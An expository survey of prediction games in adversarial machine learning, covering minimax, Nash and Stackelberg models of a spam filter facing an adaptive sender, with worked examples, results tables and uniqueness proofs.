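# Stackelberg and Nash prediction games between a learner and a data-generating adversary

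## A learner whose future data depends on its own model

A prediction game is a mathematical model of a contest between a learner, who trains a predictive model on past data, and a data generator, who produces the data the model will be used on. The standard example is email spam filtering. An email provider collects old messages, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and fits a filter to them. Spam senders then rewrite their templates until enough messages get through. The filter must therefore classify spam written to evade it, after being trained on spam written to evade an older filter or written when there was no filter.

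Most learning methods assume that training data and future data follow the same probability distribution. In spam filtering, this assumption fails because the distribution changes in response to the model. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, called this situation a "prediction game". Brückner's dissertation, *Prediction Games* (2012), gives other examples. Card fraudsters keep their withdrawals below the level that triggers an alarm, network intruders vary their methods, and viruses mutate under drugs that doctors chose with the help of a predictive model. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, found that newer filters, trained on top of the language models GPT-2 and BERT, worked well on ordinary spam but remained susceptible to spam that an attacker had deliberately modified.

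Prediction games mostly concern attacks at application time, when the filter is already running. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from attacks that tamper with the training data beforehand. The wider field of performative prediction studies any model whose use alters the data it is meant to predict, with or without an adversary. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) shows how a game in which the learner moves first fits into this field as a special case.

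### The two players and their costs

The training sample has $n$ messages. Message $i$ has a feature vector $x_i$, for example with one entry per word, and a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The learner chooses a weight vector $w$, and the filter blocks a message $x$ if its score $w^\top x$ is positive. The data generator chooses a changed version $\dot x_i$ of every message, but the labels stay the same because rewritten spam is still spam. $\dot x$ denotes the whole changed sample.

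Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give each player a cost to minimise. With subscript $L$ for the learner and $G$ for the data generator, and with the penalties that they use in their examples, the costs are

$$\theta_L(w,\dot x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\ell_L(w^\top\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

$$\theta_G(w,\dot x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i}\,\ell_G(w^\top\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_G}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2$$

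Each player's cost is a weighted loss plus a penalty. The weights $c$ are positive and sum to one for each player. They allow some messages to matter more than others. For example, blocking a customer's legitimate mail can be disastrous for the provider's business, while a missed spam message uses some processing and storage. The data generator is a single player representing all senders, honest and dishonest, so the model does not include competition among spammers.

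A loss function $\ell$ maps a score and a true label to a number that measures how bad the result is for the player. The obvious choice for the learner is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but it is hard to optimise. It is flat except for one jump, so a small change in $w$ usually leaves it unchanged and there is no slope to follow. Two common substitutes, for a score $z$, are the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yz})$ and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yz)$, the latter used in support vector machines, which look for a wide gap between the classes. For the data generator, Brückner and colleagues use $\log(1+e^{z})$. This loss ignores the label and increases with the score, because a sender is worse off when a message is blocked, even if it is spam. For a spam message with score $+2$, the loss is 0.13 for the learner and 2.13 for the sender (before weighting). At a score of $-2$,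 these losses are swapped.

The second term in each cost is a regulariser, which penalises the player's own action. For the learner, it keeps the weights small so that the filter does not rely too heavily on a few words that happened to separate the classes in this sample. For the data generator, it is the transformation cost, which is needed because a spammer who rewrites an advertisement beyond recognition may get it delivered but will sell nothing. The squared distance only roughly measures this commercial damage, since deleting the product's name counts no more than deleting a filler word, but some such penalty or limit seems necessary. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) argues that in earlier models with an unrestricted attacker, the attacker's data can turn into nonsense, and that a classifier trained against nonsense does poorly on real data. The constants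 $\rho_L$ and $\rho_G$ set the strength of the penalties on large weights and large changes, respectively.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, which rules out false minima where a search could get stuck. The sender's loss $\log(1+e^{z})$ is convex but has no minimum, because it keeps falling as $z$ falls. A strongly convex function, such as $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere and therefore has exactly one minimum. Adding a strongly convex penalty to a convex loss gives a strongly convex sum. So with convex losses and these penalties, each player's problem has a single solution once the other player's action is fixed. But neither cost is in general convex in both actions together, because the score multiplies $w$ by $\dot x_i$, and much of the difficulty of the field comes from that product.

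Both formulas use the training sample, although the players want to minimise their expected cost under the distribution of future mail, which they cannot compute. Brückner and colleagues therefore represent the sender's new way of writing by the effect it would have had on the messages already in hand. The learner can train on the resulting transformed sample, $\dot x$. The test data are the real messages that arrive after both players have committed themselves, and they may not resemble $\dot x$. The penalty on $w$ also makes some allowance for this difference.

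### Worst-case training, and the trouble with it

The simplest assumption about the data generator is that it only wants to do harm. Worst-case training, or minimax training, chooses the $w$ that solves

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\dot x}\;\theta_L(w,\dot x),$$

where $\dot x$ ranges over whatever changes the model allows. This treats the contest as a zero-sum game, one in which every gain to one player is an equal loss to the other. It asks for very little knowledge. The learner needs a set of possible changes and no theory of the sender's motives, and the resulting bound on the loss over the transformed sample holds even against a sender who acts foolishly, provided the changes stay inside the set. The price is a filter that defends against changes no sender has any reason to make.

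Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, object to the zero-sum model because a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details is not pursuing the reverse of the provider's goal of catching nearly all spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost \$20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about \$200 million worldwide. This hundredfold difference would not by itself rule out a zero-sum model, because multiplying one player's costs by a hundred does not change that player's preferences.

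The zero-sum model fails because the two parties' interests are not exactly opposed. If the filter wrongly blocks a legitimate message with a score of $+2$, the learner and the sender each incur a loss of 2.13 under the logistic losses above. Their loss functions are identical for legitimate mail because both want the message to get through. If the filter instead lets through a spam message too garbled for anyone to tell what it is selling, the learner has made a mistake but the spammer has gained nothing, yet in a zero-sum model the attacker would gladly send such a message.

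Brückner and Scheffer computed how their modelled sender would respond to a filter and found the same asymmetry. At the lowest transformation penalty they tried, the sender added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and about three per legitimate one, although the model penalized changes to both kinds equally. This result comes from the model rather than from observing real senders, though it agrees with the common-sense view that most honest correspondents never think about spam filters.

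In a non-zero-sum game, each player has a separate cost function, and the two functions may conflict without being exact opposites. But the learner must then specify the spammer's cost function, and if it guesses wrong, it loses the protection that worst-case training would have given.

### Moving at the same time

Once the sender has separate interests, the learner needs some way to predict what the sender will do. Game theory starts from the best response, the action that minimises a player's own cost given the other player's action. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(w^*,\dot x^*)$ in which each action is a best response to the other:

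$$\theta_L(w^*,\dot x^*)=\min_{w}\theta_L(w,\dot x^*),\qquad \theta_G(w^*,\dot x^*)=\min_{\dot x}\theta_G(w^*,\dot x).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. The concept suits games in which each player commits without seeing the other's choice.

Brückner and colleagues list the conditions that must hold for the learner to have good reason to play such an equilibrium: the players act simultaneously, both know both cost functions and all the available actions, both act rationally in that each seeks its own lowest cost, and there is only one equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because if there are two equilibria and the learner follows one while the sender follows the other, the resulting combination can be arbitrarily bad for either player. Strong convexity of each player's own problem does not guarantee uniqueness, and Brückner and colleagues needed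 further conditions to prove it.

### Moving one after the other

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and then responds. Heinrich von Stackelberg proposed the idea in economics in 1934 for two competing firms. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, works through two firms that sell the same good at a price that falls as their total output rises. The order in which they choose their output affects their profits. Suppose the price starts 12 above the unit cost and drops by 1 for each unit sold. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one commits first, it makes 6 units and earns 18, while the other's best response is to make 3 units and earn 9.

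In the version of Brückner and Scheffer, the learner leads by fixing the filter and the data generator follows. Write $S(w)$ for the set of the sender's best responses to a given filter:

$$S(w)=\arg\min_{\dot x}\theta_G(w,\dot x),\qquad w^*\in\arg\min_{w}\;\max_{\dot x\in S(w)}\theta_L(w,\dot x).$$

The filter $w^*$ together with a best response to it is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The formula resembles worst-case training, except that the maximum runs only over changes that are optimal *for the sender*, rather than over every possible change. This difference disappears when the game is zero-sum, and worst-case training is then itself a Stackelberg solution. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a zero-sum game has the same equilibria for both orders of play.

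The Stackelberg learner still has to know the sender's cost function and rely on the sender to minimise it, but it no longer needs a unique equilibrium or a sender who doesn't know the filter. If the sender has just one best response to each filter, the learner also loses nothing within the model by going first, since it could commit to a Nash filter and get the Nash outcome.

It is not obvious whether email is better described by simultaneous moves or by a learner who moves first, and the same research group has argued for both. Providers do not publish full descriptions of their filters, so Brückner and colleagues call a fully informed sender a pessimistic approximation of reality. But a spammer can send test messages and see what arrives, and Brückner and Scheffer conclude that a learner facing such an opponent may be ill-advised to play the Nash equilibrium. *Low-Complexity Algorithm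 for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) still uses the leader-follower model, with a data provider who pushes each prediction towards a preferred value while keeping the data close to the original.

Brückner also considers a third order of play, in which the learner sees the new, unlabelled mail before training. The learner must then correct for a known difference between training and test inputs, but in Brückner's spam experiments the methods for doing so hardly improved on a baseline model trained as if nothing had changed. Real filtering continues over many rounds. Brückner treats each round as a new one-shot game, partly because the repeated game is much harder to solve and partly because testing a solution would require a real spammer willing to play several rounds.

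### Bilevel programs and ties

The Stackelberg problem is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem that has another optimisation problem among its constraints. The learner chooses $w$ at the upper level, and the sender chooses $\dot x$ at the lower level. Bilevel programs are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so no known method solves all of them in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. Brückner and Scheffer reduced the Stackelberg problem to a single-level problem by making extra assumptions.

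The definition is also incomplete whenever the follower has several best responses. In an example from Salas, the leader picks a number $x$ to minimise $|x|+y$, and the follower picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $-xy$. The follower chooses $y=0$ when $x$ is negative and $y=1$ when $x$ is positive. At $x=0$ every $y$ is equally good for the follower, so the leader's objective could take any value from 0 to 1.

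The optimistic reading assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the leader picks $x=0$ and has a loss of 0. The pessimistic reading assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader, so $x=0$ gives a loss of 1. A slightly negative $x$ gives a smaller loss, which approaches 0 as $x$ approaches 0 from below but never reaches it, so the problem has no exact solution. (Some authors write "strong" for optimistic and "weak" for pessimistic, as in *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026).) The pessimistic version is also harder to compute. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes it as in effect a three-level task, because the solver must also search among the follower's optimal responses for the one that is worst for the leader.

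The $\max$ in the Stackelberg formula above expresses the pessimistic reading, which is the natural one for a spammer. Benfield and colleagues argue that an attacker has no reason to cooperate with the filter at application time. The two readings agree if the sender's loss is convex, the transformation cost is a squared distance and the sender can move the feature vectors anywhere, because $\theta_G$ is then strongly convex in $\dot x$ and $S(w)$ has a single member. Brückner and Scheffer built their method on that case. Benfield and colleagues assumed neither convexity nor uniqueness, so they had to solve the pessimistic problem directly.

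## The first game models, 2004 to 2010

### One attack and one reply

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues built one of the earliest formal models of a filter whose opponent reacts to it. They started from naive Bayes, which was then the standard method of spam filtering. A naive Bayes filter treats the words of a message as independent evidence. For each word, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds these logarithms to get a score and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

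The threshold for blocking a message depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. Dalvi and colleagues gave the learner 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a missed spam message. The learner lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the experiment. With a 10-point penalty, the learner should block a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. With a 1,000-point penalty, the ratio must exceed 500.

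The spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through, pays for every feature changed, and cannot touch legitimate mail. For a message $x$ that the filter would block, the spammer looks for the cheapest disguise $\dot x$:

$$\min_{\dot x}\ \sum_j W_j(x_j,\dot x_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\big[\mathrm{LO}(x_j)-\mathrm{LO}(\dot x_j)\big]\ \ge\ \mathrm{gap}(x)$$

Here $W_j$ is the price of changing feature $j$, $\mathrm{LO}$ is its log odds, and $\mathrm{gap}(x)$ is the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. Suppose the gap is 3 and each of several innocent words would lower the score by 0.8 at a price of 1. The spammer adds four of them, because the total price of 4 is less than the 20 gained by getting the message through. If the cheapest disguise has a price of 20 or more, the spammer sends the message unchanged. With unequal prices, finding the cheapest disguise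 is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but dynamic programming can solve it to any desired precision if the log odds are rounded.

The learner then works out what spam will look like after this treatment. Legitimate mail stays as it was, and so does the overall share of spam. Only the probability of seeing a particular message, given that it is spam, changes:

$$P_A(\dot x\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=\dot x}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

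$A(x)$ is the version of $x$ that the spammer would send, so the sum runs over every original that the spammer would send as $\dot x$. The new filter weighs costs as before, but with these probabilities. Nobody can list all possible originals, so Dalvi and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the sum and found that the lower bound alone gave good decisions.

The spammer responds optimally to the original filter, believing that the learner suspects nothing, and the learner then responds optimally to that spammer. This is one round of response, not an equilibrium, and the spammer might well want different changes against the new filter.

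Dalvi and colleagues stopped there partly because a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute. They proved that one exists in the special case where every change of one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible, but computing it requires the exact probability of every possible message. In general, the number of available actions grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They also thought it highly unrealistic to expect optimal play from a spammer, and equilibrium theory doesn't specify how to play against an opponent who plays badly.

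They tested the filter on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the errors were as follows:

| Attack | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, new filter | Legitimate mail blocked, naive Bayes | Legitimate mail blocked, new filter |
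|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 2 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

The recovery is nearly complete for the first two attacks, but the test favours the learner because the simulated spammer has exactly the prices and budget the learner assumed, and otherwise behaves as assumed too. There were 93 misses when the spammer added words and 94 without any attack. This suggests that the new filter caught practically all the disguised messages and missed the ones that needed no disguise.

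The learner blocks less legitimate mail because it assumes that spammers disguise every suspicious message they can. If a suspicious message could have been disguised but was not, the learner concludes that it is legitimate, and its probability given spam in the formula above is zero. A spammer who kept sending the old template would therefore get past the new filter, although the old filter would have stopped the message.

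In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek criticized another assumption as unrealistic: that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. They instead studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer a classifier.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. To keep it simple, they had the spammer fit a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions each round and attack that model. When the spammer could only add words, play never settled, and the learner's average score alternated between two values. The added words became common in spam and stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. They then became rare in spam and counted as signs of legitimate mail again, so the spammer went back to them. The adversary-aware filter still did better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

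This model is not zero-sum, although Benfield and colleagues list it as such. The learner loses up to 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, while the spammer gains nothing.

### Training against the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, took the worst-case approach to building a classifier that still works when some of its features disappear, whatever the cause. A camera pixel may die, or a word such as "hurricane" may indicate spam for a few weeks and then disappear from it. In each training example, their adversary sets to zero the $K$ features whose removal harms classification most.

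Feature $j$ of message $i$ contributes $y_iw_jx_{ij}$ to the correct classification of that message. The contributions add up to the margin $y_iw^\top x_i$, and the hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. The most damaging deletion removes the $K$ largest contributions. If $s_i$ is their sum, the worst-case loss on the message is

$$\max(0,\;1-y_iw^\top x_i+s_i).$$

Suppose four features contribute 2, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.3 to the margin. The margin is 2.5 and the ordinary loss is zero, but deleting the first feature leaves a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. If the contributions are 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the margin is again 2.5, but the worst single deletion leaves a margin of 1.8 and no loss. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore pushes the learner to spread its weight over many features. The usual penalty on $\|w\|^2$ has a similar effect, but it does not depend on which features matter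 for a given message.

The learner minimises $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ plus a constant times the sum of these losses. Globerson and Roweis removed the inner maximisation of worst-case training by linear programming duality, which expresses the same $s_i$ as a minimum:

$$s_i=\min_{z_i,\;v_{ij}\ge 0}\;Kz_i+\sum_j v_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_iw_jx_{ij}\ \text{ for all } j$$

The variable $z_i$ is a cut-off, and $v_{ij}$ is the amount by which a contribution exceeds it. In the first example with $K=2$, a cut-off of 0.5 gives $2\times0.5$ plus an excess of 1.5, for a total of 2.5. This is the sum of the two largest contributions, and no other cut-off gives a smaller total. Everything is now a minimisation, so the learner can solve the whole problem as one convex quadratic program. The program has on the order of $nd$ variables for $n$ messages and $d$ features, compared with $n+d$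 for an ordinary support vector machine. In 2006 this size limited the method to roughly a thousand messages and a thousand features.

Requiring the adversary to delete the same $K$ features from every message weakens it but makes the computation harder. The learner's problem is still convex, but finding the worst deletion seems to require trying every combination of $K$ features.

Globerson and Roweis tested their classifier on SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features. They trained on 50 messages and deleted up to 50 features from the test messages. Their classifier made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine, even when no features were deleted. They suggested that the data had drifted or that the ordinary machine had overfitted the small sample. On 5,000 emails from one of their own mailboxes, the advantage lasted up to about 20 deletions. Beyond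 that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

These deletions were random, and Globerson and Roweis chose $K$ on held-out messages that had undergone the same random deletion. The experiments are evidence of robustness to missing words, but they provide little evidence of robustness to a spammer who chooses which words to delete. The model also doesn't match spam well. Its adversary deletes words from legitimate mail as readily as from spam, faces no penalty for doing so, and can't add words, although adding words was the spammer's main tactic in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues.

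Other worst-case methods differ mainly in what the adversary can choose. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) presents the minimax probability machine, in which the adversary picks the probability distribution of each class. The learner knows only each class's mean and covariance, and minimises the highest misclassification probability that any pair of distributions with those values could produce. Brückner and Scheffer interpret this geometrically as an adversary who moves the training points within ellipsoids.

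In 2007, Teo and co-authors published a support vector machine for invariances. It still alters training examples individually, but replaces deletion with any transformations the designer considers plausible, and trains on the most harmful one for each example. Brückner and his co-authors later used it as a comparison in their email experiments. In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir stayed closer to the deletion problem. They solved an approximation by linear programming and proved bounds on the resulting error.

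### Letting the attacker move first

Some researchers still gave the attacker its own interests and looked for an equilibrium, but made the attacker the leader. Liu and Chawla did this in 2009. According to Benfield and colleagues, the follower in Liu and Chawla's model has a single best response, so ties do not arise. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, give the fullest argument for having the attacker move first.

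In their game, the attacker chooses a transformation $T$ that changes the distribution of the bad class, for example by scaling a feature up or down. The learner observes the changed distribution and fits the best classifier $h_T$ to it. The attacker foresees this and chooses the $T$ that maximises

$$W(T)=\int_{L(h_T)} g(T,x)\,f_b^T(x)\,dx,$$

where $f_b^T$ is the density of the bad class after the change, $L(h_T)$ is the region that the classifier lets through, and $g(T,x)$ is the profit from a bad item that passes, which shrinks as the change grows. An equilibrium exists if the set of transformations is compact (closed and bounded, in the simplest case) and $W$ is continuous. Continuity can fail. In one of their examples, a particular transformation makes the two classes identical, the classifier passes everything, and the attacker's gain jumps to its maximum from a much lower level nearby.

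Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues argue that this order matches how organisations maintain classifiers. The learner chooses the features and the type of model before the game starts, and the attacker knows that a classifier is there. The learner then only has to retune the parameters when the incoming data shift, which takes much less work than switching to another type of model.

Unlike Dalvi and colleagues, they wanted to forecast how well a set of features would work once both sides had adapted, so that an organisation could decide which features were worth paying for. One of their examples compares three features, each used alone to separate two equally common classes. The good class always has mean 1, and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 before any attack. The error rates before the attack follow from these distributions.

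| Mean of bad class | Attacker's loss of profit per unit of change | Error before attack | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 4.0 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The third feature separates the classes best at first but worst after the attacker responds, because the attacker can change it freely. The feature that is hardest to change does not end up separating them best either, because it separated them less well to begin with.

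Transformation costs also matter for the comparison with worst-case training. In an example with two features, the equilibrium error was 5.6%. When Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues ignored the costs and looked for the most harmful transformation, the error was 11.1%, and they misidentified the feature the attacker would change most. They also applied the model to online loans, where applicants can lie about owning a home at no cost if the lender never checks. The lender can estimate the effect of verification by rerunning the model with a higher cost.

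All of this depends on knowing the attacker's profit function. The general method also requires heavy computation because it fits a new classifier for each of thousands of candidate transformations. For larger sets of features, a heuristic that treats the features one at a time replaced it.

Brückner and Scheffer objected to having the attacker move first. If the attacker reveals how future data will differ before the learner commits to a model, the learner only has to train on the transformed data, which is a simple optimisation problem. In their view, this contradicts the intuition of learning against an adversary. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had conceded that for a fixed transformation the problem "reduces to a regular learning problem", but argued that the difficulty lies in predicting which transformation the attacker will choose.

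That answer is good enough for forecasting, where the learner will retrain later, but weaker for someone who has to release a filter today. Although the classifier $h_T$ is the best reply to $T$, $T$ need not be the attacker's best reply to $h_T$, so an attacker who sees the filter before acting may choose something other than $T$. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues has the same weakness, since they derived it from an attack on the previous filter.

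## Simultaneous moves: Nash prediction games, 2009 to 2012

At a Nash equilibrium, the attacker has no reason to change its behavior once the filter is in place. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer tried to show when a prediction game has exactly one such equilibrium and how to compute it. Their theorem was incorrect, and its 2012 replacement has stricter conditions.

Brückner gives outbound spam filtering, where a provider checks the mail its own customers send, as a case in which simultaneous moves are plausible. The spammer and the provider each have to commit to a guess about the other. A spammer who misjudges the filter is likely to lose the account and has little chance to learn by trial and error. If the provider misjudges the spam, other providers may block its servers before it can retrain the filter.

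### The theorem of 2009

Brückner and Scheffer assumed that both losses are convex and twice differentiable in the score, that both penalties are strictly convex, and that each player chooses from a compact, convex set. They also required that, for any fixed label, one loss rises with the score and the other falls. For spam, for example, the learner's logistic loss falls as the score rises, while the sender's loss rises. They claimed that under these conditions there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, however weak the penalties are.

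Their proof relied on a criterion that J. Ben Rosen published in 1965. Write $a=(w,\dot x)$ for a pair of actions. Take the gradient of each player's cost with respect to that player's own action, and stack the two gradients in one vector $g(a)$, the pseudo-gradient. At an equilibrium $a^*$, neither player can lower its cost by moving in any allowed direction, so

$$g(a^*)^\top(a-a^*)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every allowed } a.$$

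If $a'$ were a second equilibrium, it would satisfy the same inequality. Setting $a=a'$ in the inequality for $a^*$ and $a=a^*$ in the one for $a'$, then adding the two, gives $(g(a^*)-g(a'))^\top(a^*-a')\le 0$. A game therefore has at most one equilibrium if this product is positive for every two different pairs of actions. This property, called strict monotonicity, holds whenever the matrix of derivatives of $g$, the pseudo-Jacobian $J$, is positive definite everywhere, which means $v^\top Jv>0$ for every nonzero vector $v$.

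Rosen's criterion is still in use. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) applies it to a game among several learners, and *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) uses a weighted form of it for reinforcement learning with several agents.

Brückner and Scheffer split $J$ into two matrices and argued from their eigenvalues that the sum was positive definite. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found the error in 2010, according to the preprint of the paper in which Brückner and colleagues corrected it. For symmetric matrices the argument would have worked. But $J$ is generally not symmetric, because the entries on one side of its diagonal come from the learner's cost and those on the other side from the sender's. For such matrices, positive eigenvalues prove much less:

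$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A+B=\begin{pmatrix}2&10\\10&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The only eigenvalue of $A$ and of $B$ is 1, but $A+B$ has eigenvalues 12 and −8. $A$ itself is not positive definite, since $v^\top Av=-8$ for $v=(1,-1)$.

### Three equilibria from one message

Kanzow joined Brückner and Scheffer for the 2012 paper, in which they described the earlier result as "unproven". A small example, which is in neither paper, shows that the theorem is also false. Take a single spam message with a single feature, whose value is 14 before any change. Give both players logistic losses and set both penalty constants to 0.1. All the conditions of 2009 hold if both actions come from a large enough interval, but the game has three equilibria:

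| Filter weight $w$ | Feature value after the change $\dot x$ | Learner's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 10.28 |
| 1.23 | 2.37 | 0.13 | 9.72 |
| 0.61 | 7.92 | 0.03 | 6.71 |

If the filter relies heavily on the feature, the sender removes nearly all of it, and the learner then needs a large weight to detect what is left. If the filter relies on it only a little, the sender changes less, and a small weight is enough. Both players would prefer the last row, but a player who moves without seeing the other's choice cannot know which row the other will choose from. If the learner picks the weight 0.61 while the sender picks the value 0.80, the learner's cost is 0.50, higher than in any of the equilibria. If the learner instead picks 1.67 and the sender picks 7.92, the sender's cost rises to about 15.

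Mix-ups of this kind are why Brückner and colleagues insist on a unique equilibrium. But even a unique equilibrium does not protect the learner from a sender who accepts a loss to hurt it. Brückner and Scheffer had already noted that the Nash filter can do worse against such a sender than a filter trained for the worst case.

### What survived from 2009

Brückner and Scheffer had a second theorem, about losses that are exact opposites, $\ell_G=-\ell_L$, and Kanzow's objection does not touch it. Such a game is still not zero-sum, because each player also has a penalty of its own. But subtracting the sender's penalty from the learner's cost changes none of the learner's best responses, since the learner has no control over that penalty. The result is a single joint cost that the learner minimises and the sender maximises:

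$$\theta_0(w,\dot x)=\sum_i \ell_L(w^\top\dot x_i,y_i)+\Omega_L(w)-\Omega_G(\dot x),$$

where $\Omega_L$ and $\Omega_G$ are the two penalties. If the game has a unique equilibrium, it solves $\min_w\max_{\dot x}\theta_0$. The calculation is almost the same as in worst-case training, except that the attacker now weighs the damage against the transformation cost.

Their experimental results also remain valid, since a filter can work well without being the only equilibrium. They used 65,000 public emails from 2000 to 2002 and 40,000 private ones from 2000 to 2007, and trained each filter on 200 messages drawn from the oldest 6,000. The modelled sender could raise or lower each word's value in a spam message by up to half but could not change legitimate mail. On later mail, the Nash filter, the joint-cost filter and a worst-case support vector machine all separated spam from legitimate mail significantly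 better than ordinary logistic regression or an ordinary support vector machine. The Nash filter had no advantage over the joint-cost filter, which was slightly better on the public mail.

The Nash filter did better when the players' costs differed from message to message. In that test, the provider paid to store each message it did not delete, in proportion to file size, while every blocked spam message mattered equally to the sender. The Nash filter gave the best trade-off between storage and delivered legitimate mail at almost every threshold. The two worst-case methods could not take file sizes into account, so the fairer comparison is with versions of the ordinary classifiers that did, and the Nash filter beat those too.

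### Existence

For the 2012 paper, Brückner and colleagues first proved that at least one equilibrium exists. They assumed that:

- both losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score;
- both regularisers are strongly convex and twice continuously differentiable;
- both sets of actions are non-empty, compact and convex.

Under these assumptions, each player has a single best response to the other's action, and it changes continuously as that action changes. Brückner gives an example with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. Plotted in a square, one player's best responses form an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right, and the other's form one from bottom to top. The curves must cross at least once, and each crossing is a Nash equilibrium. In Brückner's example they cross three times, so the game has three equilibria.

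Most of these assumptions are mild. The squared penalties satisfy them, and any large ball can serve as the compact set. The hinge loss does not satisfy them because it has a kink, but a smoothed version does. Requiring convex action sets is a problem for features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a word is present, because the sender must then be allowed to choose fractions too. Brückner and colleagues expect this extra freedom to make the filter more defensive than it should be, though still less defensive than worst-case training would make it.

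The assumption that the sender's loss is convex is more questionable than the papers on Nash prediction games suggest. A spammer gains nothing from a blocked message whether its score $z$ is 2 or 20, but the convex loss $\log(1+e^z)$ is about ten times as large at $z = 20$ as at $z = 2$.

### Why the equilibrium is unique

The main idea of the new proof is already visible with one message and one feature. Write $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ for the first and second derivatives of a loss with respect to the score $w\dot x$. The pseudo-Jacobian is

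$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\dot x^2\ell_L''+\rho_L & w\dot x\,\ell_L''+\ell_L'\\ w\dot x\,\ell_G''+\ell_G' & w^2\ell_G''+\rho_G\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now assume that the two losses have the same second derivative, $\ell''$. For any vector $v=(p,q)$,

$$v^\top Jv=\ell''(\dot x\,p+w\,q)^2+\rho_L\,p^2+(\ell_L'+\ell_G')\,pq+\rho_G\,q^2.$$

The squared term is never negative, because the losses are convex. If the second derivatives differed, this term would not be a perfect square and could be negative. The remaining terms are positive for every nonzero $v$ if $4\rho_L\rho_G>(\ell_L'+\ell_G')^2$, so strong enough penalties guarantee a single equilibrium. The 2009 condition only made the product $\ell_L'\ell_G'$ negative or zero. This keeps the eigenvalues of the matrix of penalties and slopes positive, but it does not guarantee that $v^\top Jv$ is positive, because $v^\top Jv$ depends on the sum of the slopes.

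With $n$ messages, the two players may give the same message different weights, $c_{L,i}$ and $c_{G,i}$, and the perfect square would be lost again. Brückner and colleagues avoided this by replacing the data generator with $n$ separate players, each of whom controls one message and minimises the full cost $\theta_G$. This game has the same equilibria as the original, because the sender's choices for different messages do not restrict one another. But the proof can now multiply each of the $n$ gradients by its own positive constant, which changes no best response:

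$$g_r(w,\dot x)=\big(r_0\nabla_w\theta_L,\ r_1\nabla_{\dot x_1}\theta_G,\ \dots,\ r_n\nabla_{\dot x_n}\theta_G\big),\qquad r_0=1,\quad r_i=\frac{c_{L,i}}{c_{G,i}}.$$

They then wrote the pseudo-Jacobian of this larger game as a sum of three matrices, $J_r=J^{(1)}+J^{(2)}+J^{(3)}$.

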